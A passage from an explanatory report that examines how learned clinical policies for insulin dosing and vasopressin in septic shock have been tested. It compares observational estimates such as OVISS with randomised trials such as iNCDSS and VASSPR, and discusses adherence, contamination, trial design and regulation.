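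*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the controlled trial that came next. The trial randomly assigned 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals to iNCDSS or to senior doctors with more than ten years' experience. Recruitment took place in 2021 and 2022, before the RL-DITR paper came out. Doctors first chose each patient's type of insulin treatment, so the system decided only the doses. In the iNCDSS group, doctors checked those doses on their morning rounds.

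| | iNCDSS | Senior doctors | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 75 | 74 | |
| Time in target range | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Average glucose, mmol/L | 7.8 | 8.0 | −0.25 (−0.75 to 0.24) |

Ying and colleagues designed a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the old one. They decided beforehand to accept up to 6 percentage points less time in the target range. The interval excludes a loss that large, so the trial succeeded, but the result doesn't show that the system was better. Low and high glucose episodes were about equally common in both groups, and nobody in either group had glucose below 40 mg/dL (2.2 mmol/L).

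The two iNCDSS studies show how much a control group matters. Glucose fell by 3.4 mmol/L in the study without one, whereas in the study that compared the system with senior doctors, the average difference was 0.25 mmol/L and could easily be zero. The comparison isn't exact, since the first figure is the change from the first day to the last and the second is based on a five-day average measured with a different device. Still, most of the 3.4 mmol/L drop was probably what usually happens when patients with high glucose go into hospital.

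We should also expect equal performance from a system that learned to predict doctors' doses. It could still be useful on a ward without a diabetes specialist, but the trial took place on specialist wards, with patients whose main problem was diabetes.

### Adherence and contamination

A trial of a policy tests the policy together with what doctors do with it. Zhao points out that doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, which creates a joint policy of doctor and software. In the simplest case, where doctors either follow the advice exactly or do what they would have done anyway, the joint policy is

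π(joint) = c × π + (1 − c) × μ

where c is the probability that doctors follow the advice. In reality c varies from patient to patient, and some doctors compromise.

Adherence is the share of recommendations that doctors follow. A high figure is hard to interpret unless researchers also know what the doctors would have prescribed without the advice. Suppose 80 of a system's 100 recommendations match the dose the doctor already intended, and doctors follow those 80 plus 10 others. Adherence is 90 per cent, but doctors followed only half of the recommendations that differed from their own plans.

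In the randomised trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 iNCDSS recommendations (98.9 per cent). Either the doses were nearly always close to what the doctors wanted, or the doctors were approving them without much thought. Researchers could tell which by asking doctors, at least for a sample of patients, to write down a dose before seeing the system's. Because doctors departed from only eight recommendations, the trial also provides almost no evidence about whether they can catch the system's mistakes.

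The standard analysis, called intention to treat, keeps all patients in their randomly assigned group, whether or not their doctor followed the advice. Comparing only patients whose doctors followed the advice with the control group would bring back the confounding that affects agreement analysis.

Contamination occurs when the policy influences the treatment of control patients. A doctor advised to give less fluid to ten patients may start giving less to the eleventh, who is in the control group. Suppose following the policy would prevent four deaths per hundred patients. If 70 per cent of the policy group and 20 per cent of the control group get treatment that follows it, and the benefit is the same in everyone, the expected difference in deaths between the groups is (0.7 − 0.2) × 4 = 2 per hundred. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients.

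Poor adherence and contamination make the two groups in a trial more alike, which makes benefit harder to show but noninferiority easier. If doctors ignored a bad policy completely, it would appear as good as the doctors' own decisions.

### Randomising patients, hospitals or periods

Assigning individual patients by chance gives the most precise comparison for a given number of patients, but the same doctors often treat both groups. Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising whole hospitals. This costs precision because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The number of patients has to grow by a factor of

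1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. With 200 patients per hospital and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 3. The number of hospitals matters as well. If a trial has six hospitals, one that happens to take the sickest patients can upset the balance between the groups.

A compromise is to randomise periods, so that each hospital switches the policy on in some months and off in others. Each hospital can then be compared with itself, but doctors may still apply what they learned from the policy after it is switched off. Staffing and the mix of illnesses also change over the year, so different hospitals need different schedules.

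Researchers can test some treatments in a micro-randomised trial, which randomises every decision. Zhao recommends this design for health apps that send frequent prompts, such as HeartSteps. It works when the outcome soon follows the decision, such as the number of steps someone takes after a suggestion to walk. It would be of little use for finding out which of 18 vasopressor decisions caused a death 90 days later.

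Whatever the design, the policy changes the records that hospitals collect from then on. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* warns that this change can invalidate earlier estimates of a policy's value. A team that retrains the policy on those records also needs to know which doses doctors chose because the policy recommended them.

### Reporting guidance and regulation

DECIDE-AI, an international guideline from 2022, covers the first small studies in which doctors use an AI system's advice with real patients. It lists 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones that a paper on such a study should report. They include the version of the system, how it fitted into the doctors' work, how often their decisions agreed with its advice, errors, and how researchers assessed ease of use. The guideline only covers reporting, so following it does not show that a system is useful.

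In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A doctor can hardly do that when a neural network produces a single vasopressor dose, so such a policy would probably count as a device. If a device poses a significant risk, researchers need approval from both the Food and Drug Administration and an ethics board before studying it in patients.

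The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis policy could well belong in class III. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for such devices, including human oversight. Even silent tests can involve a good deal of regulatory work. Theilen and colleagues are running theirs under the device regulation and an international standard for device studies, with ethics approval in each country.

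### How few tests there are

As of December 2026, no randomised trial of a learned policy for fluids, vasopressors or ventilator settings appears to have reported results. The vasopressin trial reported in 2026 assigned patients to earlier use of the drug, not to a policy's advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care* (Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja) describes reinforcement learning studies in intensive care as largely retrospective, and Zhao finds the same across healthcare.

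Diabetes has more trials, partly because glucose responds within hours and is easy to measure. *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) found that doctors helped by an algorithm with mealtime insulin did no worse than doctors giving the best usual care. TrialX's *Validation of insulin dose* lists a pilot randomised trial of a neural network trained on more than 20 years of hospital data. But a 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, cautions that "AI-assisted" covers very different kinds of program. A good result for an automatic insulin pump is therefore not evidence for a policy learned from hospital records.

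"Clinical results" in a title can also mean less than it seems to. Jafar and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced decision support system for individuals with diabetes*, used reinforcement learning to adjust two settings that people use to calculate their insulin injections, one for the carbohydrate they eat and one for correcting high glucose. In a simulator, time in the target range rose from 51 to 64 per cent over eight weeks, and time below the range fell from 9 to 1.9 per cent. Two older algorithms reached 61 and 58 per cent of time in range.

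The clinical part measured only agreement. In two people followed for 16 weeks, the algorithm's recommendations fully matched an endocrinologist's for 89 per cent of the carbohydrate settings and 76 per cent of the correction settings. For 23 users of a commercial insulin system, the recommendations matched the real changes in mealtime doses 62 per cent of the time. These comparisons are closer to a silent test than to a trial of treatment, and they don't show whether the recommendations would have improved anyone's glucose.

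The AI Clinician team intends to run a randomised trial. Imperial College London has registered a study to precede it, *AI Clinician XP2*, in which the system would run in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registration lists an estimated 64 participants, apparently counting doctors as well as patients, and says the study is not yet enrolling.

The trial after that would have to be much larger. The team now estimates that the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by a relative 10 per cent, far less than the original off-policy estimate implied. If 20 per cent of patients die under usual care, the death rate would fall to 18 per cent. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would need about 6,000 patients in each group, even if clinicians in the treatment group always followed the system's advice and it never influenced care in the control group.

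## Vasopressin in septic shock: a policy from records and a trial of earlier treatment

One learned policy for septic shock, published in 2025, would start the drug vasopressin in far more patients than doctors do. A randomised trial reported in 2026 tested an overlapping question by comparing earlier with later vasopressin in nearly 4,000 patients.

### When to add vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first, but high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm, damage its muscle and suppress the immune system. Vasopressin is a natural hormone that also narrows blood vessels, and patients in septic shock tend to have too little of it. Adding it lets doctors use less norepinephrine. But vasopressin is expensive and can deprive the fingers or bowel of blood. A patient whose shock was about to ease would also have recovered without it.

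The 2021 Surviving Sepsis guidelines, which SCCM updated in 2026, suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine alone doesn't raise blood pressure enough. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) points out that the guidelines set no firm norepinephrine dose at which to add it. Hospitals differ widely in when they do so. One group of Californian hospitals typically added vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min (micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute), and a group in Pennsylvania at 0.6.

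Hospital records make early vasopressin look beneficial. *Early Vasopressin Administration in Septic Shock* describes a registry of 5,837 adults, 2,001 of whom received vasopressin as well as norepinephrine. Mortality rose with the time before doctors started vasopressin and with the patient's norepinephrine dose at that point. But only patients who need a lot of norepinephrine reach a dose of 0.5, so the late starters include the patients whose shock was hardest to control. They exclude patients who improved at 0.2 and never needed a second drug.

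De Nadal's own study of 155 patients shows how strong such an association can be. The hospital's rule was to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25, and not before. In-hospital mortality was 30.6 per cent among patients whose care followed the rule and 52.6 per cent among the rest. The published percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the rule never received vasopressin, so in most cases doctors followed it because the patient never needed a norepinephrine dose that high. The association remained after adjustment for recorded severity, but de Nadal warns that unmeasured differences between the patients could still explain it.

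### The OVISS policy

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in the OVISS study (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*), learned a policy for this decision from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They kept 628 other patients from the same hospitals for an internal test. They then validated the policy externally on 10,217 patients: 6,251 from 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania, 3,056 from Boston and 910 from a national database. That database supplied 208 of the study's 232 hospitals, with four or five patients each.

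All the patients were already on norepinephrine. Their records begin an hour after the onset of shock and run for up to 120 hours, in 1-hour steps. At each step the policy decides whether to start vasopressin, based on 14 measurements that change over time and fixed facts such as age. Its decisions depended most on time since the onset of shock, the SOFA score (a 0 to 24 measure of organ failure), norepinephrine dose and lactate.

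The reward combined death in hospital with lactate, blood pressure, the SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and replaces some of the norepinephrine, so giving it can increase the reward even if it doesn't improve the patient's chance of survival.

The table compares the policy with the doctors in the external data. The last four rows give medians.

| | Doctors | OVISS policy |
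|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The policy differs from practice much more in how many patients get vasopressin than in how soon they get it. Its typical start is only an hour earlier than the doctors', and in the Boston data it is an hour later.

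The policy scored 31 points higher than the doctors on weighted importance sampling (95 per cent interval 15 to 52). The reward has its own scale, so these points don't convert into deaths prevented.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared, hour by hour, patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done with patients whose doctors did not. The odds of death were 19 per cent lower when care matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is an agreement analysis, but it is better than most because its weights adjust for changes in a patient's recorded condition during the stay.

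### Warning signs in the same paper

Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the policy recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338. The published counts imply that treatment matched the policy throughout for about 850 of the 10,217 patients, including those for whom vasopressin was neither recommended nor given. The 338 probably have by far the largest weights in the importance sampling estimate, because a doctor was unlikely to start the drug in any particular hour. The estimate therefore depends heavily on them, and the main article gives no effective sample size.

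In the internal test, the policy's advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. This result is too imprecise to count for or against the policy, so the test provides no clear evidence of benefit at the hospitals the policy came from. The external data contain about 16 times as many patients, which alone would make the interval about four times narrower.

The association with mortality also depended on technical settings. When the team lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The results were not statistically significant with 2-hour steps, or when the five parts of the reward had equal weight. Each change produces a somewhat different policy, and a loss of significance doesn't prove no benefit. Still, a large effect on survival should not disappear when the time step changes from one hour to two.

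The E-value was 1.46, which is low. It was calculated with the usual method for common outcomes, which treats the square root of the odds ratio (here 0.9) as a risk ratio. The same calculation for the upper end of the odds ratio's confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27. A hidden factor associated with both treatment and death by risk ratios of only 1.27 each could therefore be enough to remove the statistical significance.

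The source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess, are obvious candidates for confounders, and the data included neither. A patient with a perforated bowel and one with a urinary infection can have similar blood pressure and lactate but very different chances of survival. A confounder could create a false benefit only if it moved the chance of following the policy and the risk of death in opposite directions. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that it would have to raise both, but a factor that did so would hide a benefit.

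The team also ran two negative controls. One tested whether matching the policy was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). Even severe confounding would not show up in this test, because a confounder such as a perforated bowel affects whether a patient dies but not whether the hour is odd or even.

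The other control was a rule that gives everyone vasopressin two hours after shock begins. Following this rule was not clearly associated with mortality either (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). But it is a poor negative control because early vasopressin might work, so the result is better read as evidence about early vasopressin. The policy gives the drug to 87 per cent of patients, typically at four hours. If that saves many lives, giving it to everyone at two hours should also have been associated with lower mortality. Either the exact hour matters a great deal, or something other than vasopressin explains much of the lower mortality associated with the policy.

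Matching the policy was also associated with less than half the odds of kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). That interval is too narrow. Based on the paper's figures, only about 1,470 patients in the external data appear to have started this treatment after the onset of shock, so the interval should be at least as wide as 0.42 to 0.52. The calculation may have counted multiple hours from the same patient as independent evidence.

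Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects. One possible reason they list for the lower mortality is that doctors who start vasopressin early watch their patients more closely. If that is the reason, giving the policy's advice to less attentive doctors would not lower their patients' mortality.

### The VASSPR trial

A randomised trial can separate the effect of early vasopressin from differences in the patients who receive it and the doctors who prescribe it. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, VASSPR, at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. An older trial, in which vasopressin seemed to help only patients with less severe shock, was part of the reason for VASSPR.

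Each hospital recommended starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min, counting other vasopressors at their equivalent dose. Hospitals began with a randomly assigned threshold and switched to the other every month. Patients stayed in their original group even if the hospital switched the next day. The plan covered 186 hospital-months, so differences between hospitals and seasons should largely cancel out.

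When a doctor ordered norepinephrine for septic shock, the computer system offered a linked order for vasopressin with the current threshold. A nurse started vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached that threshold. Doctors could still start vasopressin at a different norepinephrine dose or not use it at all. The trial excluded no one who met its entry conditions and did not require individual consent. *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* uses the PRECIS-2 tool to rate how closely the trial resembles ordinary care, and gives it 4 or 5 out of 5 on all nine scales.

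The trial included 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that survival, time since leaving hospital and other measures of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups over 28 days. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes.

Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with the lower threshold. The protocol lists ten safety outcomes without adjusting for multiple comparisons, so one small difference could be due to chance. But a real effect is medically plausible, because vasopressin makes the heart pump against more resistance.

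Neither news report gives death rates or a confidence interval, but the size of the trial allows a rough calculation. With almost 2,000 patients in each group, about a third of whom die, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference in mortality is about three percentage points. Peltan and colleagues had planned for 2,050 patients in total, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0 to 27.6 per cent. With nearly twice as many, that chance was about 95 per cent.

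### What VASSPR implies for the OVISS policy

VASSPR makes a large average benefit from earlier vasopressin unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a benefit of the size OVISS suggests. Peltan and colleagues expected from past records that about 70 per cent of patients would reach a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, and that 40 per cent of those would die under the higher threshold. If the odds ratio of 0.81 applied to all patients who reached that dose, their mortality would fall to about 35 per cent and mortality in the whole group by about 3.5 points. VASSPR would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

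The real contrast may have been smaller, because doctors didn't have to follow the thresholds. If departures from the thresholds halved the effect, mortality would fall by less than two percentage points, and the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of not detecting it.

VASSPR also tested a different rule from the one OVISS produced.

| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the start | Several measurements, reassessed every hour | Total dose of other vasopressors |
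| Norepinephrine dose at the start, µg/kg/min | Median 0.20, with the middle half of starts between 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.1 or 0.4 |
| Comparison | Policy against doctors' recorded decisions | One recommended threshold against the other |
| Patients | Already on norepinephrine for septic shock | Starting any vasopressor for septic shock |
| Main outcome | Death in hospital | Death anywhere within 28 days |

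Peltan and colleagues enrolled the first VASSPR patient on 1 February 2024, before OVISS appeared in March 2025, so they did not design the trial to check OVISS.

About half of the policy's starts fall outside the range between the two thresholds, so the policy could help patients even if neither threshold is better than the other. For example, it might start vasopressin early in patients whose shock is about to worsen and wait in those about to improve.

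The policy is less likely to help by selecting the right patients, because it would treat nearly everyone. Suppose early vasopressin makes no difference to mortality on average, but lowers it by three points in the 87 per cent of patients whom the policy would treat. It would then have to raise mortality by 20 points in the other 13 per cent. If the policy has a worthwhile benefit, most of it probably comes from choosing the right hour. OVISS provides little direct evidence about timing, since only 338 patients started vasopressin in the hour the policy recommended.

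VASSPR's data could help test this idea, and Peltan and colleagues plan to share them on request. Researchers could calculate whether the OVISS policy would start vasopressin in each patient when the norepinephrine dose first reached 0.1, before the two thresholds called for different treatment. If the policy correctly identifies who needs the drug early, the lower threshold should reduce deaths among patients for whom the policy would start vasopressin then, and have less benefit for the others. Because the trial assigned the thresholds at random, hidden differences in illness would be an unlikely explanation for such a pattern. But each comparison would include only some of the trial's patients, so it could detect only a large difference.

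### How doctors have read the two studies

Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that the policy was "associated with reduced mortality" and say that bedside use would first require randomised trials. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents this association as a causal effect in its title.

The same article quotes Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor at Cottage Health who was not an author of the study. She says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do, and she is right, because the study never tested the policy on patients. But she also took OVISS as support for the current guidelines and as evidence that outcomes are better when doctors start vasopressin at much lower norepinephrine doses, though she cautioned that "there are so many variables that could account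 for differences in outcomes." VASSPR, which came later, counts against her reading of the outcomes.

Ithan Peltan, who led VASSPR, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before giving an expensive infusion the patient may not need, according to Europa Press. This is reasonable as a general approach, but VASSPR was not a noninferiority trial, and waiting could still raise mortality by a percentage point or two. There could also be a group of patients who do better with an early start, even if the average result doesn't show it.

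### A trial of the policy itself

Testing the OVISS policy would require a trial that randomly assigns its advice. VASSPR's method would suit such a trial well. Hospitals could rotate each month between usual care, the policy's advice and a fixed threshold such as 0.25. Without the fixed threshold, researchers couldn't tell whether a good result came from the policy's timing or from giving more patients vasopressin.

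The team would first run a silent test, then use one unchanged version of the policy for the whole trial. In months assigned to the policy, the system would alert the nurse and doctor when the policy recommended vasopressin. The doctor could refuse and record a reason, such as a weak heart or a decision to limit treatment. For a sample of patients, doctors would write down their own plan before seeing the advice.

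The main outcome should be death within 28 days rather than the training reward, which the policy could improve just by replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin. An independent committee would need to watch for cardiogenic shock, abnormal heart rhythms and loss of blood supply to the fingers or bowel. In de Nadal's study, 9 of the 19 patients who started vasopressin before the hospital's threshold developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Nineteen patients are too few to establish a risk, but the possibility matters because the policy would give vasopressin to most patients.

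The trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33 to 30 per cent, and more if some doctors ignored the advice. It would need about 15,000 in each to detect a 1.5-point advantage over a fixed threshold. At VASSPR's rate of enrolment, its 13 hospitals would take more than two years to fill even two groups of 3,800.

Another trial of early vasopressin is planned. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Early Adjunctive Vasopressin for Vasodilatory Shock* lists a feasibility study of 1,000 patients, sponsored by Austin Health in Australia. Intensive care units would adopt early vasopressin at different times. Like VASSPR, the study would test when to start the drug, but it would not use a learned policy to choose the timing.
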